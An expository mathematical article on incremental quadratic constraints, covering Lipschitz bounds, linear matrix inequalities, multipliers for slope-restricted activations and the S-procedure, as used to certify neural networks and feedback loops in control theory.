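# Incremental quadratic constraints: bounding nonlinear functions and neural networks by matrix inequalities over pairs of inputs

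## Functions, pairs of inputs and matrix inequalities

An incremental quadratic constraint is an inequality that limits how a function's output can change when its input changes by a known amount. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, and researchers now also apply it to neural networks.

An image classifier computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Its users would like a guarantee that no perturbation of the picture below a certain size can change the label. A controller reads the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and issues a command. Here the effect of a perturbation over time also matters, because each command alters the state that the controller reads next. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2021) warn in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis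 via Semidefinite Programming* that even a small perturbation in such a loop can have a large effect on the system over time.

### The Lipschitz constant

Take two inputs v and v′ of a function f, with outputs w = f(v) and w′ = f(v′). The differences δv = v′ − v and δw = w′ − w are the increments. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖δw‖ ≤ L ‖δv‖

for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. For f(v₁, v₂) = 3v₁ + 4v₂ the constant is 5: a step of length 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and no other step of that length changes it by more. If a function is smooth and has a single output, its Lipschitz constant is the greatest length that its gradient reaches, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, recall in their review of the subject.

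Fazlyab and colleagues show how to use the Lipschitz constant to guarantee that small perturbations do not change a classifier's label. Suppose the correct label has a score of 3 and the only other label has a score of 1. The label cannot change until the two scores are equal, and the nearest point where they are equal is (2, 2), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the Lipschitz constant is 10, the scores cannot move that far unless the input moves by at least 0.141, so no smaller perturbation can change the label. In practice the exact constant is rarely available, and an upper bound is used instead. If the bound is 100 when the true constant is 10, the guaranteed radius drops to 0.0141, although the classifier is no less robust. Much of the work on this subject is about making such bounds smaller.

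### Quadratic forms, matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

Squaring the Lipschitz inequality and moving everything to one side gives L²‖δv‖² − ‖δw‖² ≥ 0. The left side is a quadratic form, a sum of squares and products of variables with fixed coefficients. In two variables a and b, the symmetric matrix with rows (m₁₁, m₁₂) and (m₁₂, m₂₂) defines the form

m₁₁a² + 2m₁₂ab + m₂₂b².

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives the quadratic form 2a² + 2ab + 2b², which equals a² + b² + (a + b)² and so is never negative. A symmetric matrix whose quadratic form is never negative is called *positive semidefinite*. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not positive semidefinite, even though all its entries are positive, because its form a² + 4ab + b² equals −2 at a = 1, b = −1. A two-by-two symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant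 are at least zero.

A *linear matrix inequality* (LMI) is the condition that a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on some unknown numbers be positive semidefinite, or negative semidefinite. For example, by the test just given, the matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, y) is positive semidefinite exactly when x and y are at least zero and xy is at least 1. The points (x, y) that satisfy this condition form the region on and above one branch of a hyperbola. This region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The solution set of every LMI is convex.

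A *semidefinite program* (SDP) is the problem of minimising a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Minimising x + y over the region above gives 2, at x = y = 1. Because the region is convex, a solution that no small step can improve is the best in the whole region, which makes such problems tractable for a computer.

The Lipschitz constant of 3v₁ + 4v₂ is itself the answer to a small SDP. Here δw = 3δv₁ + 4δv₂. With ρ in place of L², the form that must never be negative is

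ρ(δv₁² + δv₂²) − (3δv₁ + 4δv₂)²,

and its matrix has the rows (ρ − 9, −12) and (−12, ρ − 16). The determinant is (ρ − 9)(ρ − 16) − 144 = ρ(ρ − 25). The matrix is therefore positive semidefinite exactly when ρ ≥ 25, and the smallest admissible L is 5, as before.

That calculation requires the function to be linear, so that a single known matrix maps every δv to its δw. A nonlinear function has no such matrix, but partial knowledge of how δv and δw are related can replace it if that knowledge also takes the form of a quadratic inequality. An incremental quadratic constraint is such an inequality. It requires the quadratic form of a fixed symmetric matrix M, called the *multiplier*, in the stacked vector (δv, δw) to be nonnegative for every pair of inputs.

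### Neural networks and activation functions

A feedforward neural network is a chain of simple steps. It starts from the input, h₀ = v, and computes

hₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖhₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, n − 1, and finally f(v) = Wₙhₙ + bₙ.

Training sets the values of the weight matrices Wₖ and the bias vectors bₖ. The function φ applies the same scalar function, the *activation function*, to each entry of its argument, and each entry corresponds to one neuron. Without φ, the network would be a linear map plus a constant, so the difficulty of analysing it comes entirely from the activation functions.

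The most common of these is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Others are the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). All three are *slope-restricted*, meaning that the quotient δw/δv stays within a fixed interval for every pair of distinct inputs. For ReLU the interval is [0, 1]. For example, the inputs −1 and 3 give the outputs 0 and 3, so the quotient is 3/4. The interval is also [0, 1] for tanh, and it is [0, 1/4] for the sigmoid. Luo and colleagues correct an earlier paper that gave the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1.

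If the slope is between 0 and 1, δw always lies between 0 and δv, so the product δw(δv − δw) is never negative. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives the standard constraints for ReLU from this inequality. The inequality is quadratic in the increments, so it can be used directly in linear matrix inequalities (LMIs).

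The inequality also retains information that a Lipschitz constant loses. For example, a network with one input v, two ReLU neurons and the output ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) computes the absolute value of v, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the constants of its steps. Here the two weight matrices each have norm √2 and ReLU has constant 1, so the bound is 2, twice the true value. The product allows for a case that never occurs, in which both neurons change the output in the same direction. The slope restriction excludes this case because it implies that, as v rises, the output of the first neuron never falls and that of the second never rises.

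### Feedback loops and pairs of trajectories

Many systems in control theory consist of a linear part and one nonlinear element that feed each other. At time step k the loop has a state xₖ, and it evolves by

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bwₖ, with vₖ = Cxₖ and wₖ = φ(vₖ).

The matrices A, B and C describe the linear part. The function φ may be a saturating motor, a valve or a whole neural network. Control engineers call this arrangement a Lur'e system when φ is static, meaning its output depends only on its current input.

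The classical way to study such a loop is to find an equilibrium, a state that the system never leaves once there, and show that the distance to it shrinks. Incremental analysis instead compares two trajectories. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, give the main reason for using it with neural networks, which is that the equilibrium may shift or not exist when the biases are nonzero.

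Both cases occur even with a single state and a single neuron. In the loop xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + 0.4 tanh(xₖ + b), the equilibrium is 0 when the bias b is 0 and about 0.75 when b is 1. An analysis around the equilibrium must therefore find it again for every b. The bias cancels in a comparison of two trajectories, because adding b to both states does not change their difference. The slope of tanh lies in [0, 1], so each step multiplies the difference by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9. After 20 steps, at most an eighth of the difference remains for any b.

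The system xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + 0.5 ReLU(xₖ + b) has an equilibrium at the origin when b = 0 but no equilibrium when b = 1, where a state starting at 0 moves to 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, and keeps growing. Each step still multiplies the difference between two trajectories by a factor between 0.5 and 1, so they never move apart, even though both grow without bound. A proof that trajectories stay close to each other therefore does not show that they are bounded.

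Disturbances have a similar effect to biases. A vehicle in gusty wind never settles at a fixed state, but we can still ask whether two runs under the same gusts approach each other, or how much a small change in the gusts alters the path.

The sign of the slope also matters in feedback loops. Suppose the controller f in xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + f(xₖ) has slopes between −0.6 and 0. Each step then multiplies the difference between two trajectories by a factor between −0.1 and 0.5, so the difference at least halves in size. The Lipschitz constant of f, 0.6, would also allow slopes up to 0.6 and therefore a factor of up to 1.1, so it is not enough on its own to prove that the difference shrinks.

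Incremental properties are harder to satisfy than properties relative to one point, because they must hold for all pairs of inputs. The two kinds of property are equivalent for a linear system but can differ greatly for a nonlinear one. Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni (2022), in *On the incremental form of dissipativity*, give the example of a nonlinear resistor whose current and voltage always have the same sign, so that, measured from zero, it only absorbs power. Its curve may still have a falling stretch, where more voltage gives less current, and a battery can shift the circuit onto that stretch. Engineers build memories and oscillators from such elements. Comparing two points on the falling stretch reveals this behaviour, which does not show up in an analysis around zero.

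### History

The incremental view predates the neural networks to which researchers now apply it. George Zames, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, submitted his doctoral thesis, *Nonlinear operators of system analysis*, in August 1960. According to Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre (2021), in *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis*, Zames noticed that a nonlinear system's amplification depends on its input, and so introduced the incremental gain, the largest amplification of a difference between two input signals. This gain is the Lipschitz constant of a system that acts on signals.

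*On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) proved that a feedback loop is bounded if the gain around it is less than one. It also proved a matching result for continuity, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. In the mid-1970s, Zames and his student N. A. Schneydor studied the effect of adding a fast vibration to a nonlinear loop. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), they showed that the stabilising effect amounts to a narrowing of the incremental sector, the range of slopes between pairs of points.

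The approach then fell out of favour. Sepulchre and colleagues write that analysis around an equilibrium dominated nonlinear control in the 1980s and 1990s. They date the widespread return of interest in comparing trajectories to a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine.

The form of the constraints used in this reference comes mostly from Behçet Açıkmeşe and Martin Corless. They presented *Observers for Systems with Nonlinearities Satisfying an Incremental Quadratic Inequality* at the American Control Conference in June 2005. An observer is an algorithm that estimates the state of a system from its measured inputs and outputs. Earlier designs handled particular classes of nonlinearity, such as Lipschitz functions or functions within a sector. Açıkmeşe and Corless described each nonlinearity by a set of symmetric matrices, which they called multiplier matrices. This let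 them cover the earlier classes and several new ones with one method based on LMIs. The journal version, *Observers for systems with nonlinearities satisfying incremental quadratic constraints*, appeared in 2011.

The move to neural networks began in 2019, when Mahyar Fazlyab, Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network from the slope restrictions of its neurons. Two years later Navid Hashemi, Justin Ruths and Fazlyab extended the approach from Lipschitz bounds to incremental quadratic constraints on whole networks. By March 2026 semidefinite programming was a leading efficient method for verifying Lipschitz bounds and for training networks that satisfy them, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). The main obstacle is the size of the matrices, which Wang and colleagues note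 typically grows with the total number of neurons in the detailed formulations. In September 2026 they proposed feedback-loop stability conditions whose size depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers.

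## What one matrix says about a function

Let f turn a vector v with n entries into a vector w with m entries, and let M be a symmetric matrix with n + m rows. The function f satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint defined by M if

(δv, δw)ᵀ M (δv, δw) ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs v and v′,

where δv and δw are the increments of the input and the output. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so the left side is the quadratic form of M. A multiplier M for which this holds is *valid* for f. Açıkmeşe and Corless also let f vary with time, and then the same matrix has to work at every instant. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, ask for less: they require the inequality only for inputs from a chosen region.

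Splitting M into an n-by-n block M₁₁, an n-by-m block M₁₂ and an m-by-m block M₂₂ turns the constraint into

δvᵀM₁₁δv + 2δvᵀM₁₂δw + δwᵀM₂₂δw ≥ 0.

The first term depends only on the change in the input. A constant function has δw = 0, so it satisfies the constraint exactly when M₁₁ is positive semidefinite. The middle term depends on the direction of the output change relative to the input change. If M₁₂ is the identity matrix I, the term is 2δvᵀδw, twice the sum of the products of matching entries, and it is positive when the output changes in broadly the same direction as the input. The last term determines whether large output changes are possible.

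With one input and one output, the effect of M₂₂ is easy to work out. Dividing by δv² leaves a condition on the slope s = δw/δv:

m₁₁ + 2m₁₂s + m₂₂s² ≥ 0.

If m₂₂ is negative, the parabola opens downwards and the possible slopes form an interval. For example, the rows (0, 1) and (1, −2) give 2s − 2s² ≥ 0, so s lies in [0, 1]. If m₂₂ is zero and m₁₂ is not, the slopes form a half-line. The rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) give s ≥ 0. If m₂₂ is positive, the constraint can exclude only a bounded interval of slopes. The rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1) exclude the slopes strictly between −1 and 1. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) gives the counterpart for linear systems, where a complex number at each frequency replaces the slope and the constraint describes a circle or a half-plane.

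A matrix M is uninformative if every function satisfies its constraint, as happens when M is positive semidefinite, or if none does, as happens when its quadratic form is negative at every nonzero vector. A useful multiplier has a quadratic form that takes both signs. Its scale does not matter, because any positive multiple of a valid multiplier is also valid, as Chakrabarty, Buzzard and colleagues (2016) remark in *Simultaneous state and exogenous input estimation for nonlinear systems*.

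### Multipliers for common properties

Each property in the table corresponds to one matrix. Readers can check a row by inserting its three blocks into the expanded constraint and comparing the result with the last column. The rows with M₁₂ = ±I apply only to functions with as many outputs as inputs.

| Property | M₁₁ | M₁₂ | M₂₂ | Form that must be at least zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz with constant L | L²I | 0 | −I | L²‖δv‖² − ‖δw‖² |
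| Monotone | 0 | I | 0 | 2δvᵀδw |
| Strongly monotone, constant μ > 0 | −2μI | I | 0 | 2(δvᵀδw − μ‖δv‖²) |
| Cocoercive, constant κ > 0 | 0 | I | −2κI | 2(δvᵀδw − κ‖δw‖²) |
| One-sided Lipschitz, constant ρ | 2ρI | −I | 0 | 2(ρ‖δv‖² − δvᵀδw) |
| Scalar function with slope in [α, β] | −2αβ | α + β | −2 | 2(δw − αδv)(βδv − δw) |
| Outputs at least as far apart as inputs | −I | 0 | I | ‖δw‖² − ‖δv‖² |

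Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate the first two rows with scalar functions. The cosine has slopes between −1 and 1, so the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 is valid for it. The function v|v| is monotone, because a larger input always gives a larger output, but it has no Lipschitz constant because its slope is unbounded. Its output rises by 21 when v goes from 10 to 11, and by 201 when v goes from 100 to 101.

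The slope row includes several other rows as special cases. Setting α = −L and β = L gives twice the Lipschitz matrix. Setting α = 0 and dividing by β gives the cocoercive matrix with κ = 1/β, which approaches the monotone matrix as β goes to infinity.

Cocoercivity is stronger than monotonicity and a Lipschitz bound together. It implies both, since κ‖δw‖² ≤ δvᵀδw ≤ ‖δv‖‖δw‖ and therefore ‖δw‖ ≤ ‖δv‖/κ. For κ = 1 the inequality can also take the form

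‖δw − δv/2‖ ≤ ‖δv‖/2,

which places δw in a ball centred at δv/2. The Lipschitz constraint with L = 1 places it in a ball of twice the radius centred at zero. In the plane, the smaller disc has a quarter of the area of the larger one. A rotation by 90 degrees is monotone, because δvᵀδw = 0, and has Lipschitz constant 1, but it lies outside the smaller disc and is not cocoercive.

In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues study recurrent networks, whose state feeds back into itself. They can guarantee that trajectories converge for a larger set of weight matrices when the activation functions have slopes in [0, 1] than when the slopes are in [−1, 1].

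The one-sided Lipschitz constant can be zero or negative, and it never exceeds the ordinary Lipschitz constant. Abbaszadeh and Marquez (2013), in *Design of Nonlinear State Observers for One-Sided Lipschitz Systems*, give the example −v³. Here

δv δw = −δv²(v² + vv′ + v′²) ≤ 0,

so ρ = 0 works for all inputs. The Lipschitz constant on the interval from −10 to 10 is already 300, and it grows with the square of the interval's length.

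The two constants differ even more in a linear example. The matrix with rows (−1, −10) and (10, −1) multiplies every length by √101, about 10.05, yet δvᵀδw = −‖δv‖², so ρ = −1. If this matrix gives the velocity of a moving state, two states spiral quickly but approach each other. Half the rate of change of their squared distance is δvᵀδw, so the distance shrinks like e⁻ᵗ and is below 5% of its initial value after three units of time. Gokhale and colleagues define a contracting system by the one-sided inequality with a negative constant, in a weighted norm.

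### Ordinary and incremental constraints

An ordinary quadratic constraint applies the same quadratic form to a single input and its output, (v, w), instead of to their increments. The two requirements can differ completely. Consider

f(v) = v sin²v.

The output w always lies between 0 and v, so the ordinary constraint whose matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, −2) holds. Its quadratic form is 2w(v − w) = 2v² sin²v cos²v, which is never negative.

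Between the inputs v = 10π and v′ = 10.5π, the output rises from 0 to 10.5π, or about 33. The input moves by π/2, so the slope is 21, and the quadratic form in the increments is about −2,073. Over the next half-period the output returns to 0, with slope −21. Further out, the slopes grow without bound, both positive and negative. Because f is continuous, its slopes take every real value, so the only incremental multipliers for f are the positive semidefinite matrices, which are valid for every function.

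An incremental constraint implies the ordinary one if f(0) = 0, since one of the two inputs can be set to 0. If f(0) ≠ 0, the ordinary constraint can fail. For example, ReLU(v + 1) has slopes in [0, 1], but at v = 0 its output is w = 1, so 2w(v − w) = −2, while the ordinary constraint requires 2w(v − w) ≥ 0.

Ordinary constraints can also be sharper than incremental ones. The output w of ReLU is either 0 or the input v, so w(v − w) is zero at every input. The incremental counterpart is only an inequality, δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0. For the inputs −1 and 3, the left side is 3.

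An incremental constraint on f is an ordinary constraint on the larger function that takes the pair (v, v′) to the pair (f(v), f(v′)). Vahedi Noori and colleagues use this to extend results about ordinary constraints to incremental ones. An intermediate version keeps one input of every pair fixed. Hashemi and colleagues use it to study the stability of a known equilibrium, where it is enough to compare every state with the equilibrium.

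### The Jacobian form

Checking every pair of inputs directly is rarely practical. For a differentiable function, derivatives offer another way. Write J for the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at a given input. Take v′ = v + tη, with a fixed direction η and a small number t. Then δv = tη, and δw/t approaches Jη as t goes to zero. Dividing the constraint by t² and taking the limit gives a condition at each single input:

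M₁₁ + M₁₂J + JᵀM₁₂ᵀ + JᵀM₂₂J is positive semidefinite.

This Jacobian form is necessary for every multiplier M. For a Lipschitz bound, it requires L²I − JᵀJ to be positive semidefinite, so J cannot stretch any vector by more than a factor of L. For a one-sided bound, it requires the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 to be at most ρ, which matches the formula Abbaszadeh and Marquez take from numerical analysis.

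The condition is also sufficient if M₂₂ is negative semidefinite and J is continuous. To prove this, join v to v′ by a straight segment. As t runs from 0 to 1, the output moves with velocity u(t) = J(v + tδv)δv, and δw is the average of these velocities. The Jacobian form implies that the function

g(u) = δvᵀM₁₁δv + 2δvᵀM₁₂u + uᵀM₂₂u

is at least zero at every u(t). When M₂₂ is negative semidefinite, g is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. The value of a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values. Hence g(δw) ≥ 0, and this is the incremental constraint for the pair v, v′.

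The argument extends to ReLU networks, although they are not differentiable everywhere. A segment crosses finitely many regions on which the network is linear, and δw is a weighted average of the velocities in those regions.

If M₂₂ is not negative semidefinite, the argument can fail. For example, the last row of the table requires outputs to differ at least as much as inputs. The function v ↦ (cos v, sin v) wraps the real line around the unit circle. Its Jacobian is a column of length 1, so the Jacobian form equals −1 + 1 = 0 at every input and the Jacobian condition holds. But the inputs 0 and 2π have the same output, so the quadratic form for that pair is −4π². The velocity always has length 1, but it averages to zero over a full turn. Every pair of distinct inputs violates the constraint, because a chord of the circle is shorter than the arc it spans.

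For dynamical systems, Sepulchre and colleagues write that incremental dissipativity, an energy-like inequality, is equivalent to its infinitesimal form under smoothness assumptions. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a static function is a system without a state, so the circle is a counterexample here too. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) includes the sign condition. Its theorem on differences between successive time steps, which it checks through Jacobians, assumes that the output block is negative semidefinite.

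The same concavity makes the Jacobian form easier to check. If M₂₂ is negative semidefinite and every Jacobian lies in a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many matrices called vertices, then the condition holds throughout the polytope if it holds at the vertices. Açıkmeşe and Corless apply this to f(v₁, v₂) = sin v₁ sin v₂, whose Jacobian is the row (cos v₁ sin v₂, sin v₁ cos v₂). Both entries lie between −1 and 1, so they use the four vertices (±1, ±1). Each vertex has length √2, which gives a Lipschitz bound of √2, but the true constant is 1. The sum and difference of the two entries are sines of v₁ + v₂ and v₂ − v₁, so the Jacobian stays in the smaller square with vertices (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Checking these four vertices instead takes no more work and gives the exact constant.

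But a polytope that is too small makes the result false. For the function (sin v₁, sin v₂), Açıkmeşe and Corless list four diagonal matrices as vertices, each with one diagonal entry ±1 and the other 0. The Jacobian at the origin is the identity matrix, which is not a weighted average of these four. With that list, the vertex test would certify a Lipschitz constant of 1 for sin v₁ + sin v₂, although the true constant is √2. The correct vertices are the diagonal matrices with both diagonal entries ±1. Chakrabarty and colleagues make the same mistake for (sin v₁, cos v₂).

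The method also works when derivatives are unbounded. For example, the derivative of v|v| is 2|v|, which takes every nonnegative value. A negative m₂₂ would eventually outweigh the other terms as the derivative grows, so m₂₂ must be zero. Açıkmeşe and Corless derive the corresponding rule for vector functions whose Jacobians fill a cone, where M₂₂ must be zero on every output direction in which the derivatives can grow without bound.

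### Shifts and reflections

Let g(v) = f(v + a) + b for fixed vectors a and b. Both shifts cancel in the increments, so f and g produce the same pairs (δv, δw) and have the same incremental multipliers. The biases of a neural network are shifts of this kind. ReLU(v) and ReLU(v + 1) therefore satisfy the same incremental constraints, even though they satisfy different ordinary constraints. This invariance contributes to loose Lipschitz bounds for whole networks.

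Reflecting a function through the origin doesn't change which incremental constraints it satisfies either. Let g(v) = −f(−v). Going from v′ to v changes the input and output of g by the same amounts as going from −v to −v′ changes those of f, so f and g have the same set of increments. The reflection of ReLU is min(v, 0), which is concave, so no incremental constraint can express the fact that ReLU is convex.

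For ordinary constraints, Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive the same limitation from the quadratic form, which has equal values at (v, w) and (−v, −w). Increments have this ambiguity even without a quadratic form, because the order of the two inputs is arbitrary.

### A class of functions

One matrix describes many functions, not just shifts and reflections of a single function. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, −2) is valid for ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid, v/2, every constant and any other scalar function whose slopes stay in [0, 1]. When M₂₂ is negative semidefinite, the class of functions for which a matrix is valid contains the average of any two of its members, by the concavity argument used for the Jacobian. The class defined by the last row of the table lacks this property. It contains v and −v, which keep outputs as far apart as inputs, but not their average, the constant 0.

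A conclusion that rests only on M holds for the whole class, so it can be no stronger than the worst member permits. Suppose that φ has slopes in [0, 1] and consider

h(v) = v − 2φ(v).

The slopes of h lie between −1 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This bound is exact when φ is ReLU, since then h(v) = −|v|. When φ(v) = v/2, h is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0, but no calculation based on this matrix alone can give a bound below 1, because ReLU satisfies the same matrix inequality.

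*Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems via IQCs* (2026) calls such analysis inherently conservative for this reason. It uses integral quadratic constraints, which apply a quadratic form to whole signals over time. The breadth of the class is also useful, because a proof for the class still holds when an engineer replaces tanh with ReLU or does not know the exact curve of a valve. Control engineers call a property *absolute* when it holds for every nonlinearity in such a class. A second valid matrix can narrow the class by excluding some functions that satisfy the first.

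## How constraints are combined and what follows from them

### Sets and cones of multipliers

Açıkmeşe and Corless use sets of multiplier matrices. Such a set describes the class of functions that satisfy the constraint given by every matrix in it, so adding a matrix can remove functions from this class but cannot add any.

For a scalar function, the Lipschitz matrix with L = 1 and the monotone matrix together restrict the slopes to [0, 1]. The slope matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, −2), describes the same class on its own.

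If the multipliers M₁ and M₂ are valid for a function f, then so is a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ for any nonnegative numbers a₁ and a₂, because its quadratic form is a sum of nonnegative terms. The valid multipliers of f therefore form a *convex cone*, a set that contains all nonnegative combinations of its members. For every function, this cone includes all positive semidefinite matrices.

A combination of constraints gives no new information about f, and it usually gives less than the original constraints do together. The sum of the Lipschitz and monotone matrices gives 1 + 2s − s² ≥ 0 for the slope s, which allows slopes from about −0.41 to 2.41. Adding the positive semidefinite matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to the slope matrix widens the interval of allowed slopes from [0, 1] to about [−0.37, 1.37].

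A proof by matrix inequality needs a suitable combination of the known constraints, and which combination works depends on the property being proved. The weights a₁ and a₂ enter the matrix linearly, so a semidefinite program can search for them. The positive semidefinite part rarely appears as a separate unknown, because it is the difference between the two matrices when the program requires one to exceed the other.

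### Stacking independent components

Suppose that M₁ is valid for f₁ and M₂ for f₂, and let F(v₁, v₂) = (f₁(v₁), f₂(v₂)). The two quadratic forms are nonnegative separately, so their sum is a valid constraint on F. Only the order of the variables needs care, since the stacked vector lists all inputs before all outputs. Each block of the new matrix is block-diagonal, with the corresponding blocks of M₁ and M₂ on its diagonal. Açıkmeşe and Corless state the rule for any number of nonlinearities, which may be of different kinds. For tanh and v|v| it gives

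2λ₁δw₁(δv₁ − δw₁) + 2λ₂δv₂δw₂ ≥ 0,

with any nonnegative weights λ₁ and λ₂. In the order (δv₁, δv₂, δw₁, δw₂) the matrix has the rows (0, 0, λ₁, 0), (0, 0, 0, λ₂), (λ₁, 0, −2λ₁, 0) and (0, λ₂, 0, 0).

For a layer of neurons with slopes in [0, 1], the rule gives M₁₁ = 0, M₁₂ = Λ and M₂₂ = −2Λ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with one nonnegative weight per neuron.

Requiring the inequality to hold for every choice of weights rules out more functions than requiring it only for equal weights. Putting all the weight on neuron i gives δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0. If δvᵢ = 0, this forces δwᵢ = 0, so the neuron's output depends only on its own input. The equal-weight constraint does not guarantee this. For two neurons, it is satisfied by the linear map that replaces both inputs with their average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, even though each output then depends on both inputs.

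### Changing inputs and outputs

A linear change of variables also turns valid multipliers into valid multipliers. Let

g(x) = A₀x + A₁f(A₂x + b) + c.

The constants b and c cancel in the increments, which leaves δv = A₂δx for the input of f and δy = A₀δx + A₁δw for the output of g. If A₁ is invertible, then δw = A₁⁻¹(δy − A₀δx). The matrix R with block rows (A₂, 0) and (−A₁⁻¹A₀, A₁⁻¹) therefore turns (δx, δy) into (δv, δw), and

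(δv, δw)ᵀM(δv, δw) = (δx, δy)ᵀRᵀMR(δx, δy).

So if M is valid for f, then RᵀMR is valid for g. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove this for ordinary constraints, without the constants b and c. Gokhale and colleagues use the simplest case, where a weight matrix precedes the activation functions and nothing follows them, so A₀ = 0 and A₁ = I.

The leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, is 0.1v + 0.9 ReLU(v). Here δw = (δy − 0.1δv)/0.9, and the constraint 2δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0 becomes

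2(δy − 0.1δv)(δv − δy)/0.81 ≥ 0.

Apart from the factor 0.81, this is the slope constraint for the interval [0.1, 1].

The way back from g to f needs more. If A₂x + b does not reach every input of f, a constraint on g says nothing about f at the inputs it misses. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore require A₂ to be invertible as well, and then the multipliers of f and g correspond one to one. They show where this fails with the MaxMin activation, which returns the larger and the smaller of two inputs. Since

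max(v₁, v₂) = v₁ + ReLU(v₂ − v₁) and min(v₁, v₂) = v₂ − ReLU(v₂ − v₁),

only the difference of the inputs reaches the ReLU. Multipliers for ReLU still produce multipliers for MaxMin, but perhaps not all of them.

A change of variables can mix inputs with outputs. For a nondecreasing scalar function with input v and output w, let a = v + w and b = v − w. Then δa² − δb² = 4δvδw ≥ 0, so b as a function of a has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This holds for w = v|v|, although v|v| itself has no global Lipschitz constant. In this case b is a well-defined function of a because v + v|v| is strictly increasing, so a determines v. Açıkmeşe and Corless use such changes of variables to bring multipliers into a block-diagonal form, which lets them compute two sets of observer gains simultaneously.

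In a neural network, A₁ is usually not invertible. The last layer adds up many neurons to produce a few outputs, so δy no longer determines δw. The solution is to keep δw as an additional variable and derive what the constraints on it imply for δx and δy.

### The S-procedure

Collect all increments in one vector z. The known constraints, the *premises*, are q₁(z) ≥ 0, …, qₚ(z) ≥ 0, where each qᵢ is the quadratic form of a symmetric matrix Qᵢ. The desired *conclusion* is that q₀(z) ≥ 0 for every z that satisfies the premises. Suppose there are nonnegative numbers λ₁, …, λₚ such that

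Q₀ − λ₁Q₁ − … − λₚQₚ is positive semidefinite.

Suppose we know that q₁(z) ≥ 0, …, qₚ(z) ≥ 0 and want to show that q₀(z) ≥ 0, where each qᵢ is a quadratic form. By the S-procedure, it is enough to find weights λᵢ ≥ 0 such that q₀(z) ≥ λ₁q₁(z) + … + λₚqₚ(z) for every z, because the right side is nonnegative whenever the premises hold. This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in the weights. To bound a Lipschitz constant, we set q₀ = ρ‖δx‖² − ‖δy‖², where δx is the difference between two inputs and δy is the difference between their outputs. Minimising ρ over ρ and the weights is then a semidefinite program, and the square root of the minimum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

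A solution amounts to an algebraic identity that anyone can check by expanding it. Suppose that a scalar function has slopes in [1, 3]. Its outputs are then at least as far apart as its inputs, because

δw² − δv² = (δw − δv)(3δv − δw) + 2(δw − δv)².

The first term on the right is the premise with weight 1, and the second is a square. *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms, A Dissipativity Approach* (2022) derives such inequalities in the same way, and contrasts this method with the usual practice of finding, for each case, a clever combination of the triangle inequality, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and others.

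The procedure comes from control theory. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) reports that Lur'e and Postnikov were probably the first to use it, in the 1940s. Aizerman and Gantmacher later named it the S-method after an auxiliary matrix S, where S stands for stability. In 1971, Yakubovich became the first to prove that the method is exact for one premise.

### Exactness for one premise

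The S-procedure is *exact* if suitable weights exist whenever the conclusion follows from the premises. With a single premise, it is exact if q₁(z) > 0 for at least one z. This result is called the *S-lemma*.

Yakubovich's proof looks at the points (q₁(z), q₀(z)) in the plane as z runs through all vectors. Dines had shown that for two quadratic forms these points always make up a convex set, even if neither form is convex. If the conclusion follows from the premise, the set contains no point with q₁ ≥ 0 and q₀ < 0. Those forbidden points form a convex set too, and a straight line separates any two convex sets that do not meet. In this case the line yields nonnegative numbers μ₀ and μ₁, not both zero, such that

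μ₀q₀(z) − μ₁q₁(z) ≥ 0 for every z.

If μ₀ were zero, q₁ could never be positive, contrary to the assumption. Dividing by μ₀ gives the weight λ₁ = μ₁/μ₀.

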